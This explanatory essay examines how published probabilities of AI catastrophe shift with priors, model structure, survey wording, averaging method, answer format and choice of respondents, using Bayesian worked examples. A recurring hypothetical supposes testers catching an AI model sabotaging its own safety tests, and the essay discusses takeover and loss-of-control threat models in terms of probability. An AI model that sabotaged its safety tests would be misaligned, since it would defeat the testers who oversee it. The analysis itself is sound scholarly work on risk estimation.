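# How much published estimates of AI catastrophe depend on priors and model structure

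## What goes into a published probability of AI catastrophe

A probability of AI catastrophe is a person's or group's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause death or ruin on a global scale. People in the AI industry call it p(doom), short for "probability of doom", and they use the term for several different events, including the two defined here. An *AI catastrophe* is an AI-caused event in which more than 10% of people alive die within five years. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including a permanent loss of control over its future. An event can be one without being the other. If a plague designed with AI killed a fifth of humanity, it would be an AI catastrophe, but civilisation might recover. A permanent takeover by machines would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died in it.

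*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), lists a dozen estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe from named people, ranging from 0% (the investor Marc Andreessen) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). They note that there is no standard method for making these estimates, that many of the people listed give no timeframe, and that some use "doom" to mean extinction while others mean a permanent loss of power.

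### The dispute of autumn 2026

Until September 2026 these numbers circulated mostly among specialists. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within two days his post had more than 150 million views (Fortune, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), backed Coxon and added a figure: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed the exchange, along with Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far above human ability. Hubinger also said that the risks from current systems are low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10%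 Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*). Others commented without giving a percentage. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, wrote that the more senior the employee, the greater the concern. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

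An older estimate, from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, recirculated alongside Hubinger's, and each was repeated with the right percentage but the wrong event or deadline. When an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom) in September 2025, he said that he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go really, really well. In the answer as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported it, he mentioned neither extinction nor a date. A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cited the same interview for a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quoted Hubinger's "next decade" correctly but changed it to "by 2030" a few lines later.

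Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took Hubinger's post, which came weeks before a stock-market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, for a blunder or for fear marketing. It also offers a different explanation for the shock. Inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but a passenger who heard that figure from an aircraft maker's head of safety would get off the plane. The writer Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, found the replies from Coxon's colleagues more shocking than the resignation.

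Other commentators asked where the number had come from. Shendruk called it "a hunch with a percent sign". Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, wrote that such figures are "subjective credences built mostly from priors and judgment", with no data or model behind them. Some people who supply the figures partly agree. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, gave 10–20% in August 2026 and told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). In October, the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme position in some circles, but he declined to argue for any position because he was too uncertain.

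In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Harford (2026) asked what a sensible estimate would look like. He notes that the usual way to discipline forecasters, which comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, is to tie the forecast to something measurable, set a deadline, and wait. But if extinction happened, nobody would be left to mark the forecast wrong. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out that past events cannot give us the probability either, because the most severe catastrophes have never happened.

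Gold's description is therefore accurate but incomplete. All of these numbers rest on judgement, but people can combine judgements in quite different ways, and how they do so affects what a critic can check.

### Judgements, models and panels

Nearly every public estimate for AI is a direct judgement, the output of a multi-stage model, or an average of a panel's estimates. Research on other threats uses a wider range of methods. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) compared techniques for estimating the chance of human extinction, from asking people to building networks of linked probabilities, and complained that no existing estimate used a rigorous method suited to the purpose. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard.

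Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a direct judgement. He weighed what he knew and gave a lower limit. His post contains no calculation, so a reader who disagrees can't replace an input or dispute a step.

A multi-stage model breaks the event into stages and gives each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole event. A critic of the result can at least say which stage is wrong. The best-known example is a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who multiplied the probabilities of six premises about power-seeking AI and ended up above 10%. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* mentions that reviewers put their own numbers into the same model and got different results.

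A panel average is the middle value of many forecasters' answers to one question. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs several such panels, asked experts in May and June 2026 how likely an AI-caused global catastrophe was by 2050, and reported 2%. It also puts a similar question to four leading AI models, defining the event as the death of at least 10% of the world's population. In September 2026, their median for 2050 was 6%. Individual answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so the median depends a good deal on which four models are included.

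These methods build on one another. Someone has to supply the number for each stage of a multi-stage model by direct judgement, and each member of a panel may have used a model or just gone by feeling. Multiplying the stages still relies on judgement, but about smaller questions, and averaging the panel's answers spreads the judgement over more people. Showing that either one improves the estimate takes further argument.

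### Degrees of belief and how evidence changes them

All the figures above are *degrees of belief*, or credences, because each concerns a one-off event. A credence ranges from 0, for certainty that the event will not happen, to 1, for certainty that it will. Probabilities for coin tosses or insurance claims can instead stand for frequencies over many cases.

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing assuming another. To get the probability of A given B, divide the probability that both happen by the probability of B. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives by 2040, and a 10% chance that it arrives by then and causes a catastrophe. Their probability of catastrophe *given* superintelligence by 2040 is 10% divided by 50%, or 20%. Either number could appear in a headline as this person's p(doom).

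A *prior* is the probability a person holds before taking a stated body of evidence into account, and a *posterior* is the probability they hold afterwards. Both terms are relative to that evidence, so a posterior becomes the prior when new evidence arrives. The *likelihood ratio*, which connects the two, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the catastrophe will happen than if it will not. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is equally probable either way and should not change the probability of catastrophe. Metcalf (2022), in *Bayesianism*, observes that in practice people often have a prior and a likelihood but cannot easily work out the posterior. Bayes's theorem is the rule for calculating it from the other two.

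The rule is simplest in *odds*, the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence. A probability of 10% is odds of 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. In this form Bayes's theorem is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster whose prior for AI catastrophe is 10% learns that testers have caught a leading AI model sabotaging its own safety tests. The forecaster thinks this discovery had a 60% chance of turning up if a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if none is, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 3 gives posterior odds of 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 imagined worlds, 100 end in catastrophe, and the discovery occurs in 60 of them. It also occurs in 180 of the other 900. Of the 240 worlds with the discovery, 60 end in catastrophe,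 which is 25%.

A second forecaster sees the same evidence and agrees about the 60% and the 20%, but starts from 1%. Odds of 1 to 99 become 3 to 99, so the posterior is about 2.9%, compared with 25% for the first forecaster. The two interpret the evidence identically, so the difference comes entirely from their priors.

The pattern is easier to see in *log odds*, the logarithm of the odds, because multiplication becomes addition. In base 10, the first forecaster moves from −0.95 to −0.48 and the second from −2.00 to −1.52. Both move up by 0.48, the logarithm of 3, so the gap between them stays the same. In percentage points, the gap grows from 9 to about 22, even though they have no new source of disagreement.

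### What coherence requires

Both forecasters are coherent in the Bayesian sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides the formal apparatus into the laws of probability, which constrain rational degrees of belief, and a rule of inference called conditionalization. The laws constrain the probabilities a person holds at any one time. For example, the probabilities of an event and its absence must add up to 100%, and a catastrophe by 2050 cannot be more probable than one by 2100, since the later deadline includes the earlier. Conditionalization, which the update in odds form applies, governs change over time. A person who learns a piece of evidence and nothing else should adopt as their new probability the one they previously held conditional on that evidence.

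A standard argument for the laws, the Dutch book argument, turns on betting. Imagine someone who gives catastrophe 30% and no catastrophe 80%. By their own lights, 30 pence is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the catastrophe happens, and 80 pence is a fair price for one that pays £1 if it does not. They buy both, spend £1.10, and collect exactly £1 whatever happens. (A bet on human extinction would be hard to collect, but the fault lies in the two percentages and would be the same for any event.)

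Some published sets of estimates can be tested for coherence. The four AI models' medians for an AI-caused catastrophe pass because they rise with the deadline, from 0.47% by 2030 to 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, and at each date are lower than the medians for a catastrophe from any cause. The estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's human experts pass on the same points, with 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100 for AI, against 4.2% and 10% for all causes. But the models' figure for 2050 is three times the experts', and coherence doesn't show which is more accurate.

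Neither the laws of probability nor the updating rule determines which prior to start from. Bayesians disagree about what else should, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry covers the dispute in a section on "the problem of the priors". Some critics go further and, as Loewer (1998) reports in *Probability theory and epistemology*, consider these conditions so weak that almost any reasoning can satisfy them.

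The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI Might Kill Everyone* puts the probability of doom at a few percent and calls a philosopher acquaintance's estimate of 30% perfectly sane. A commenter starts instead from the roughly one million years that a typical mammal species lasts, which suggests an extinction risk of about 1 in 100,000 per decade, and guesses that the risk for humans over the next ten years is even lower, near 1 in 10 million. All three estimates are consistent with the laws of probability. According to Skillful Reasoning's *The Problem of the Priors*, Bayesian methods remain useful for working out what one's own beliefs imply, and in debates where people roughly agree on the priors. People in the debate over AI catastrophe can readily use them for the first purpose, but they agree on too little for the second to apply much.

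### Ways of testing an estimate

Even if coherence cannot settle the number, *sensitivity analysis* can show what it depends on. This means changing a model's inputs or structure and recording how much the output changes. Sensitivity analysis comes in several forms, which can give very different impressions of the same estimate.

An invented model has three stages: developers build AI systems capable of a takeover, some of those systems seek power, and nobody stops them. If each stage has a 50% probability given the earlier ones, the probability of all three is 12.5%. Suppose the modeller would accept anything from 25% to 75% for any stage. Changing one input at a time, with the other two fixed at 50%, moves the result between 6.25% and 18.75%, a factor of three. This test is useful for finding the input that matters most, but it is a poor measure of how uncertain the result is because it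 allows for error in only one input at a time.

Varying all the inputs together gives a wider range of results. The product is about 1.6% with every stage at its lowest value and about 42% with every stage at its highest, a factor of 27. In practice, analysts have a computer draw thousands of random combinations from the ranges. How often the draws come near the extremes depends on how the inputs are correlated. If careless developers would make both the second and third stages more likely, high values for those stages will tend to occur together, and an analyst who draws each stage independently will get too few combinations in which both are high.

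Both tests deal with *parameter uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about the numbers in a model with a fixed structure. *Model structure* is the choice of stages and routes and the links between them. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates presents his result as correct given certain structural assumptions and discusses the limits of his chosen parameters separately. If the invented model keeps its three stages at 50% and gains a fourth, also at 50%, in which the takeover kills more than a tenth of humanity, the result falls from 12.5% to 6.25%. If it instead keeps the three stages and gains an independent route with a 10% chance of catastrophe, such as terrorists building a pathogen with AI's help, the result rises to about 21%. Drawing values for the original three inputs a million times would not show either change, because every draw assumes three stages and a single route.

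## How the wording of the question and the choice of respondents move survey figures

Researchers can test the sensitivity of a survey average much as they test a model's. They change the question, the form of the answer or the group of people they ask, and see how far the average moves. The best-known survey of AI researchers includes a test of this kind.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

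The research group AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 round as a preprint, and the journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) followed in October 2025. For that round, the researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published the year before at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. Of about 18,500 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied. The invitation offered $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress.

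Nearly all respondents answered two questions that mentioned extinction. One asked them to suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other asked directly for the probability of something close to an existential catastrophe, in one of three wordings assigned at random. The general wording asked for the probability that advances in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. A second asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control future advanced AI systems, and a third added "within the next 100 years" to the general wording.

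| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General wording | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, out of five | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |

Respondents were randomly assigned one of the three direct wordings, so the groups should have held nearly the same views. Yet the second wording got higher answers than the first, although it describes a narrower event. Extinction through loss of control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. The two means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 round had the same pattern, with medians of 5% for the first wording and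 10% for the second. The inconsistency is between groups, since each person saw only one wording. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

Adding the 100-year deadline lowered the mean by only 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. Either the researchers expected almost all of the risk to fall within a century, or they paid little attention to the deadline.

The five-outcome question had the lowest mean of the four, even though the same people answered it. It covers more kinds of disaster and assumes very capable machines, both of which should raise the answer. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have lowered the figure for disaster.

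Wording changed the researchers' dates even more. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the date for the same chance of machines being able to take over every *occupation* was 2116. Grace and colleagues take such effects as evidence that even the group's average answer to a single question is not an accurate guide.

### Why the median is 5% and the mean is 16%

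Choosing between the mean and the median changes the figure more than choosing among the three wordings. On the general wording, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Answers cannot go below 0%, so when half are at 5% or less, the other half can spread over a much wider range.

Eleven invented answers reproduce the pattern: 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15, 20, 50 and 70%. The median is the sixth, 5%. The sum is 176, so the mean is 16%, and the last two people supply 120 of the 176 points. If those two had said 20% instead, the mean would fall to about 9% and the median would stay at 5%. Changes at the bottom hardly register in either average. If the person who said 1% had said one in a million, the median would be the same and the mean would drop by less than a tenth of a point. (A third average,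 the geometric mean of odds, behaves the other way: very low answers drag it down, and a single 0% takes it to zero.)

The same 1,321 answers give a median risk of 5% and a mean of 16%, and a journalist can report either as the view of AI researchers. The median is the middle answer, while the mean gives equal weight to every answer, including those of the small group who think disaster more likely than not. Neither figure shows how much the researchers disagree.

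### Who replied, and when

With a response rate of 15%, the 85% who did not respond could in principle change the result completely. If most of them would have answered 1%, the median for the whole field would be about 1%. People usually suspect that worried researchers are keener to take part.

The survey team has fairly good evidence against the simplest version of this concern, that a committed minority produced the 5% median. Few people could have known from the invitation that extinction would come up, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods adds that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, while those who had thought about it a lot gave 9%. Grace and colleagues also looked up public details of 369 people who replied and 589 who did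 not. People in Asia were less likely to reply, but respondents who took their first degree there gave a median of 10%, against 5% for those from Europe and North America, so the lower response rate in Asia would have lowered the overall figure, if anything. These checks don't measure the views of the people who did not reply.

It is also not entirely clear which disasters respondents had in mind. The direct wordings combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts suspects that literal extinction accounts for a small share of the answers. A headline that reports a 5% chance of extinction therefore probably overstates the result.

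The 2023 figures are also three years old. AlexChalk (2025) asked for something more recent in a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the results of the 2024 round should be out soon. In November 2026, Kauk was still using the 2023 answers for comparison.

### Percentages and one-in-so-many odds

All the researchers answered in percentages. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described what can happen when people answer in another form. The institute asked several hundred members of the public how likely human extinction was by 2100. Their median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI, not far from what specialists had given in the institute's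 forecasting tournament.

The researchers then went back to the same people with a list of rare events with known probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1-in-30-million chance means fewer than 300. The result of a cost-benefit analysis of AI safety would therefore depend heavily on which estimate it used.

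A plausible reason is that 1% feels like the bottom of a percentage scale, and going lower requires decimals, while the "1 in X" format only requires another zero. But the experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it can't separate their effects. The examples clearly mattered, because when the institute repeated the exercise without the lowest probabilities on the list, several people chose the lowest one that remained. They may have been bad at judging tiny probabilities, or they may only have meant "as unlikely as anything you can name". In either case, 1 in 30 million measures respondents' beliefs no better than 2% did.

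Examples can also improve a guess. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, and Karger said the true answer is around 1 in 50,000. Her guess could be checked because people die of stings every year, but an estimate of extinction risk can't be checked this way.

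AI Impacts thinks the same problem does not undermine the researchers' 5%. It argues that a researcher who really believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. It also points out that people who have thought more about the risks, and so have presumably come across other rare events, give higher numbers. The first argument is weaker than it looks, because the public's median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million within the same study, so a group can give both ordinary-looking percentages and minuscule odds. The second pattern could also arise because people may think a lot about a risk they already fear.

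In a comment under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an institute employee writing in a personal capacity guessed that the effect would be smaller for experts and superforecasters (generalists selected for their accuracy), because the experts had settled views and the superforecasters were used to handling probabilities. That seems reasonable, but the institute had not yet tried the experiment on either group when Karger gave the interview.

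### The same question put to language models

In November 2026, Kauk put the general wording verbatim to 241 language models from 33 developers. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings, which control how much it reasons before answering. Each answer gave a probability, a 90% interval around it and a most likely cause. At default settings, the models' median estimate was 10.0% and their mean was 10.2%. The middle 90% of their estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers.

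More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures. Kauk's statistical model puts a typical estimate at 7.0% for a model that costs $0.03 per million input tokens and at 13.2% for one that costs $16. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimate but raised the upper bound of the interval, which was 2.7 percentage points higher at the maximum setting than at medium. Estimates from newer models were closer to one another than those from older models, but no higher.

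The models' 241 answers agree with each other much more closely than the researchers' do, but they aren't independent, because the models share sources of error. If they were independent, the standard error of their mean would be about 0.3 percentage points, roughly half the figure for the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question. Each answer can be thought of as the true probability plus an error common to all the models and an error specific to that model. Averaging many models shrinks the specific errors but leaves the common one unchanged, and the spread between models doesn't show how large the common error is.

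There are good reasons to expect the models to share a large error. Developers train them on overlapping collections of text, which probably include the published results of this survey, and also shape their answers in alignment training. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk thinks the figure is unlikely to be an independent judgement and suggests that it reflects an average of what people have written. If so, counting it alongside the human surveys would count some of the same opinions twice. The link with price is harder to explain this way. Kauk suggests that more capable models may have some information about their own abilities, but the study can't show this, and price is only a rough proxy for capability.

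### An audience that chose to come

AI Impacts tried to keep people's opinions from determining who took its survey. A March 2026 survey at Harvard University gives some idea of what happens without such precautions. It was conducted at a public talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people, from an audience of about 180, who filled in the same form before and after the talk.

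Before the talk, the people who had chosen to attend already gave a median answer in the 40–60% band and a mean of 50.5%, some 34 points above the AI researchers' mean. An hour of talk, discussion and questions raised their mean by only about 6 points, to 56.9%. Their starting estimates did not correlate significantly with prior familiarity with the topic, so the gap with the researchers doesn't seem to come from how much they had read.

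Self-selection cannot explain all 34 points. The form added an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, which should raise the answer. It also had respondents choose from seven bands, and those who were unsure may have picked the middle one, 40–60%, where the median fell. The two surveys were also separated by more than two years of rapid progress in AI.

Another question on the form allows a cleaner comparison because pollsters had already used it word for word elsewhere. It asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The surveys were taken at different times, but the audience and the undergraduates, both at Harvard, differed by more than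 50 percentage points on the same question.

### How far each choice moved the figure

We can compare these effects on one scale by expressing them as multiples of the odds, since a given multiple means the same thing whether the starting estimate is 2% or 50%.

| What changed | Figures compared | Change in odds | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, from AI advances to loss of control | Medians of 5% and 10% | Up 2.1 times | Nothing by design |
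| Average, from median to mean | 5% and 16.2% | Up 3.7 times | Nothing; the same answers |
| Answer format, from percentages to "1 in X" | Medians of 2% and 1 in 30 million | Down about 600,000 times | Examples of rare events |
| Sample, from AI researchers to the Harvard audience | Medians of 5% and about 50% | Up 19 times | Added instruction, answer bands, date |
| Sample, from AI researchers to language models | Medians of 5% and 10% | Up 2.1 times | Date; request for an interval and a cause |

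Of these effects, that of wording is the best established and among the smallest. Answer format had a very large effect, but the evidence comes from one study of the general public, and the examples in that study may have caused much of the difference. The factor of 19 reflects the combined effect of the Harvard audience and the altered question.

Even the modest effects are large compared with those of ordinary evidence. The hypothetical forecaster who learned that a leading AI model had sabotaged its own safety tests multiplied the odds of catastrophe by 3. Switching from the researchers' median to their mean multiplies the odds by more than 3 without any new information about AI.

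## How the starting probability carries through to the result

If a reader adopts one of these survey figures as a prior and then updates on news about AI, the choice of figure affects every later estimate. A short derivation shows by how much.

Let C stand for the catastrophe and E for the evidence. Bayes's theorem gives the probability of each outcome after someone learns E:

P(C given E) = P(E given C) × P(C) ÷ P(E)

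P(no C given E) = P(E given no C) × P(no C) ÷ P(E)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels P(E) and leaves the odds form of the theorem. In logarithms, it reads:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

This is why the two forecasters who learned of the sabotaged safety tests stayed the same distance apart in log odds. The same is true of any two people who agree on the likelihood ratio, however strong the evidence is and whether it raises or lowers the odds. If one person's prior odds are ten times another's, their posterior odds will also be ten times the other's.

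The table applies a likelihood ratio of 10, which is strong evidence of danger, to five priors.

| Prior | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 10 to 999 | 1.0% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 10 to 99 | 9.2% | 8.2 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 10 to 9 | 52.6% | 42.6 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 40.9 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 90 to 1 | 98.9% | 8.9 |

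Everyone in the table makes the same update, but the rise in probability varies from less than 1 percentage point to more than 40, because probability equals odds ÷ (1 + odds). When the odds are tiny, the divisor is almost 1, so multiplying the odds by ten multiplies the probability by about ten, which still leaves it small. Near 100%, the probability has little room to rise. The same update has a larger effect in between, because a small change in log odds moves the probability in proportion to p × (1 − p), which is about 25 times larger at 50% than at 1%.

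This makes it easy to misjudge other people's reactions. Someone who goes from 0.1% to 1% after alarming news can look as if they ignored it, next to a colleague who goes from 10% to 53%. In fact the first person has accepted the evidence in full and ended up roughly where a person with a 1% prior began. To reach 50%, they would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 999, while the colleague needed only 9. (In real disputes people often disagree about the likelihood ratio as well, which adds a gap of its own.)

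### Where priors on AI catastrophe come from

Forecasters usually look for a prior in a *reference class*, a group of past cases whose frequency can be used to estimate the probability of a new one. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected dozens of reference classes for AI that surpasses humans in all areas. The resulting priors for AI-caused human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes.

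New technologies are the most obvious reference class, and so far none of them has caused a catastrophe. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a draft of the essay published as *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, looked for events that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade. He found 11 since 1500, all of them wars, famines or epidemics. He extrapolated from the way frequency falls with severity, and put the chance of an event that kills 10% at 0.2% a year, or 5% over 25 years. Only two events on his full list killed more than 10%, the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death, and two in some 2,000 years is closer to 0.1% a year. Steinhardt argues that the arrival of a new technology should not by itself move anyone far above the base rate. He nevertheless adds 10 percentage points for AI over those 25 years. This larger part of his total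 rests on his judgement that AI can copy itself, adapt and coordinate, as the pathogens and armies behind past disasters did.

Freitas-Groff tried to estimate a prior probability of extinction from the record of inventions alone. Because that record contains no extinctions, he had to choose a starting prior for the estimate itself. He used the standard Jeffreys prior, which puts the average chance of extinction at 50% before any inventions are counted. After n dangerous-looking inventions and no extinctions, the estimate falls to 1 ÷ (2n + 2). Grouping the inventions into about ten kinds gives 4.5% for the first ten years after a new one. Counting about 90 inventions separately gives 0.5%. Another common prior, which treats every frequency as equally likely, would give 1 ÷ (n + 2), or 8.3% for the ten kinds. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the choice of inventions is subjective and that the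 result depends heavily on the prior. He suggests treating the result as an upper bound, since it ignores how long humans have already survived.

Species extinctions give much lower figures. By Steinhardt's reading of the fossil record, a species lasts about a million years on average, so its chance of dying out in a given century is about 1 in 10,000. The forum commenter who put the risk for the next decade near 1 in 10 million started from the same fact. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used only the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of ending the species each year, its chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so they treat that rate as almost certainly too high. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long is about 10%, and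 they conclude that the true rate is probably lower.

Some writers object that this record is biased, because nobody could be alive to observe an extinction in their own past. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this does not bias the record. A more serious objection for AI is that the record covers natural causes, and surviving asteroids and volcanoes for 200,000 years is little evidence that humanity would survive a machine nobody has built before.

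People who expect the worst from AI tend to prefer a different reference class, the arrival of a more capable competitor. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Steinhardt reports that about 34% of mammal species weighing 10 kg or more died out as humans spread across the world between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with roughly 4% expected from the background extinction rate. Losses were 5% in southern Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans, and 67% in Australasia, where they had not. A changing climate also contributed to these extinctions.

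About half of large animal species went extinct after humans arrived, but these extinctions all followed the spread of a single species. Chimpanzees and gorillas are also intelligent, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, they have wiped out nothing. He shows how much this matters by averaging the rate over more species, which gives 6.3% per species for the eight living great apes and 0.11% for some 450 primates. The main objection to this reference class is that hunting, disease and lost habitat may have little in common with anything AI would do. Humans also get to design the AI, whereas the extinct animals had no such control over humans.

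Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, based his prior instead on powerful agents that rivals already hold in check. He was reviewing a draft of Carlsmith's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He wrote that China is a misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and a huge army, and that Amazon has great power without sharing all of society's goals, yet competition and correction contain them both. He didn't estimate how often such agents are contained, but this prior was his main reason for halving Carlsmith's probability that misaligned AI would permanently disempower humanity, from 40% to 20%. He also cut the probability that such a takeover would be an existential catastrophe from 95% to 50%, partly because of another prior, that evolution is a crude process and still produced human morality, so training might do as well. These two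 changes reduced the draft's overall estimate from about 5% to 1.3%. He lowered it further, to 0.5%, because he doubted that the relevant systems would be possible by 2070.

Carlsmith replied that chimpanzees have lost control of their future to humans, even though no single human has taken over the world and human institutions restrain one another. Several AI systems could likewise hold each other in check and still leave humans with no say. States and firms are also a less reassuring comparison if the question is how much they control. Freitas-Groff used them as a reference class for that question and estimated that they control, on average, 20% of the resources otherwise available to individuals.

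Critics call this sort of exchange "reference-class tennis" because each side can always respond with another class. Freitas-Groff replies that it at least reveals which comparison a high or low estimate relies on. Running several of his priors for human extinction through the same evidence, again with a likelihood ratio of 10, shows how much the choice of prior affects the result.

| Reference class | Prior | Posterior |
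|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats such as asteroids, over 50 years | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| Dangerous inventions, over 50 years | 3.9% | 29% |
| Newly capable species, over 50 years | 6.7% | 42% |
| Large animals after humans arrived | 50% | 91% |
| Large animals, averaged over eight great apes | 6.3% | 40% |
| Large animals, averaged over 450 primates | 0.11% | 1.1% |

When the classes are combined, the result still depends heavily on which average is used. Freitas-Groff's ordinary average for the 50-year risk is 3.75%, while his geometric average, which the lowest figures pull down, is 0.03%. Updating on the evidence in the table would raise these to 28% and 0.3%.

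People's general expectations about the world probably influence which reference class seems natural to them. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, from 80,000 Hours, summarises work by the Forecasting Research Institute in which sceptics tended to expect gradual change and a resilient world, while concerned experts expected more abrupt shifts.

### Dividing the possibilities equally

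Someone who trusts none of these classes might start from ignorance, using the *principle of indifference*, which assigns two possibilities equal probability when the evidence favours neither. For a die that looks symmetrical, it gives each face a probability of 1 in 6. But the principle can give different probabilities when there is more than one way to list the possibilities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a square whose sides are between 1 and 4 cm long. If each centimetre of length is equally probable, the chance that the side is between 1 and 2 cm is 1 in 3. Squares with sides of 1 to 2 cm have areas of 1 to 4 cm², out of a possible range of 1 to 16 cm². If each square centimetre of area is equally probable instead, the chance of getting one of these same squares is 3 in 15, or 1 in 5.

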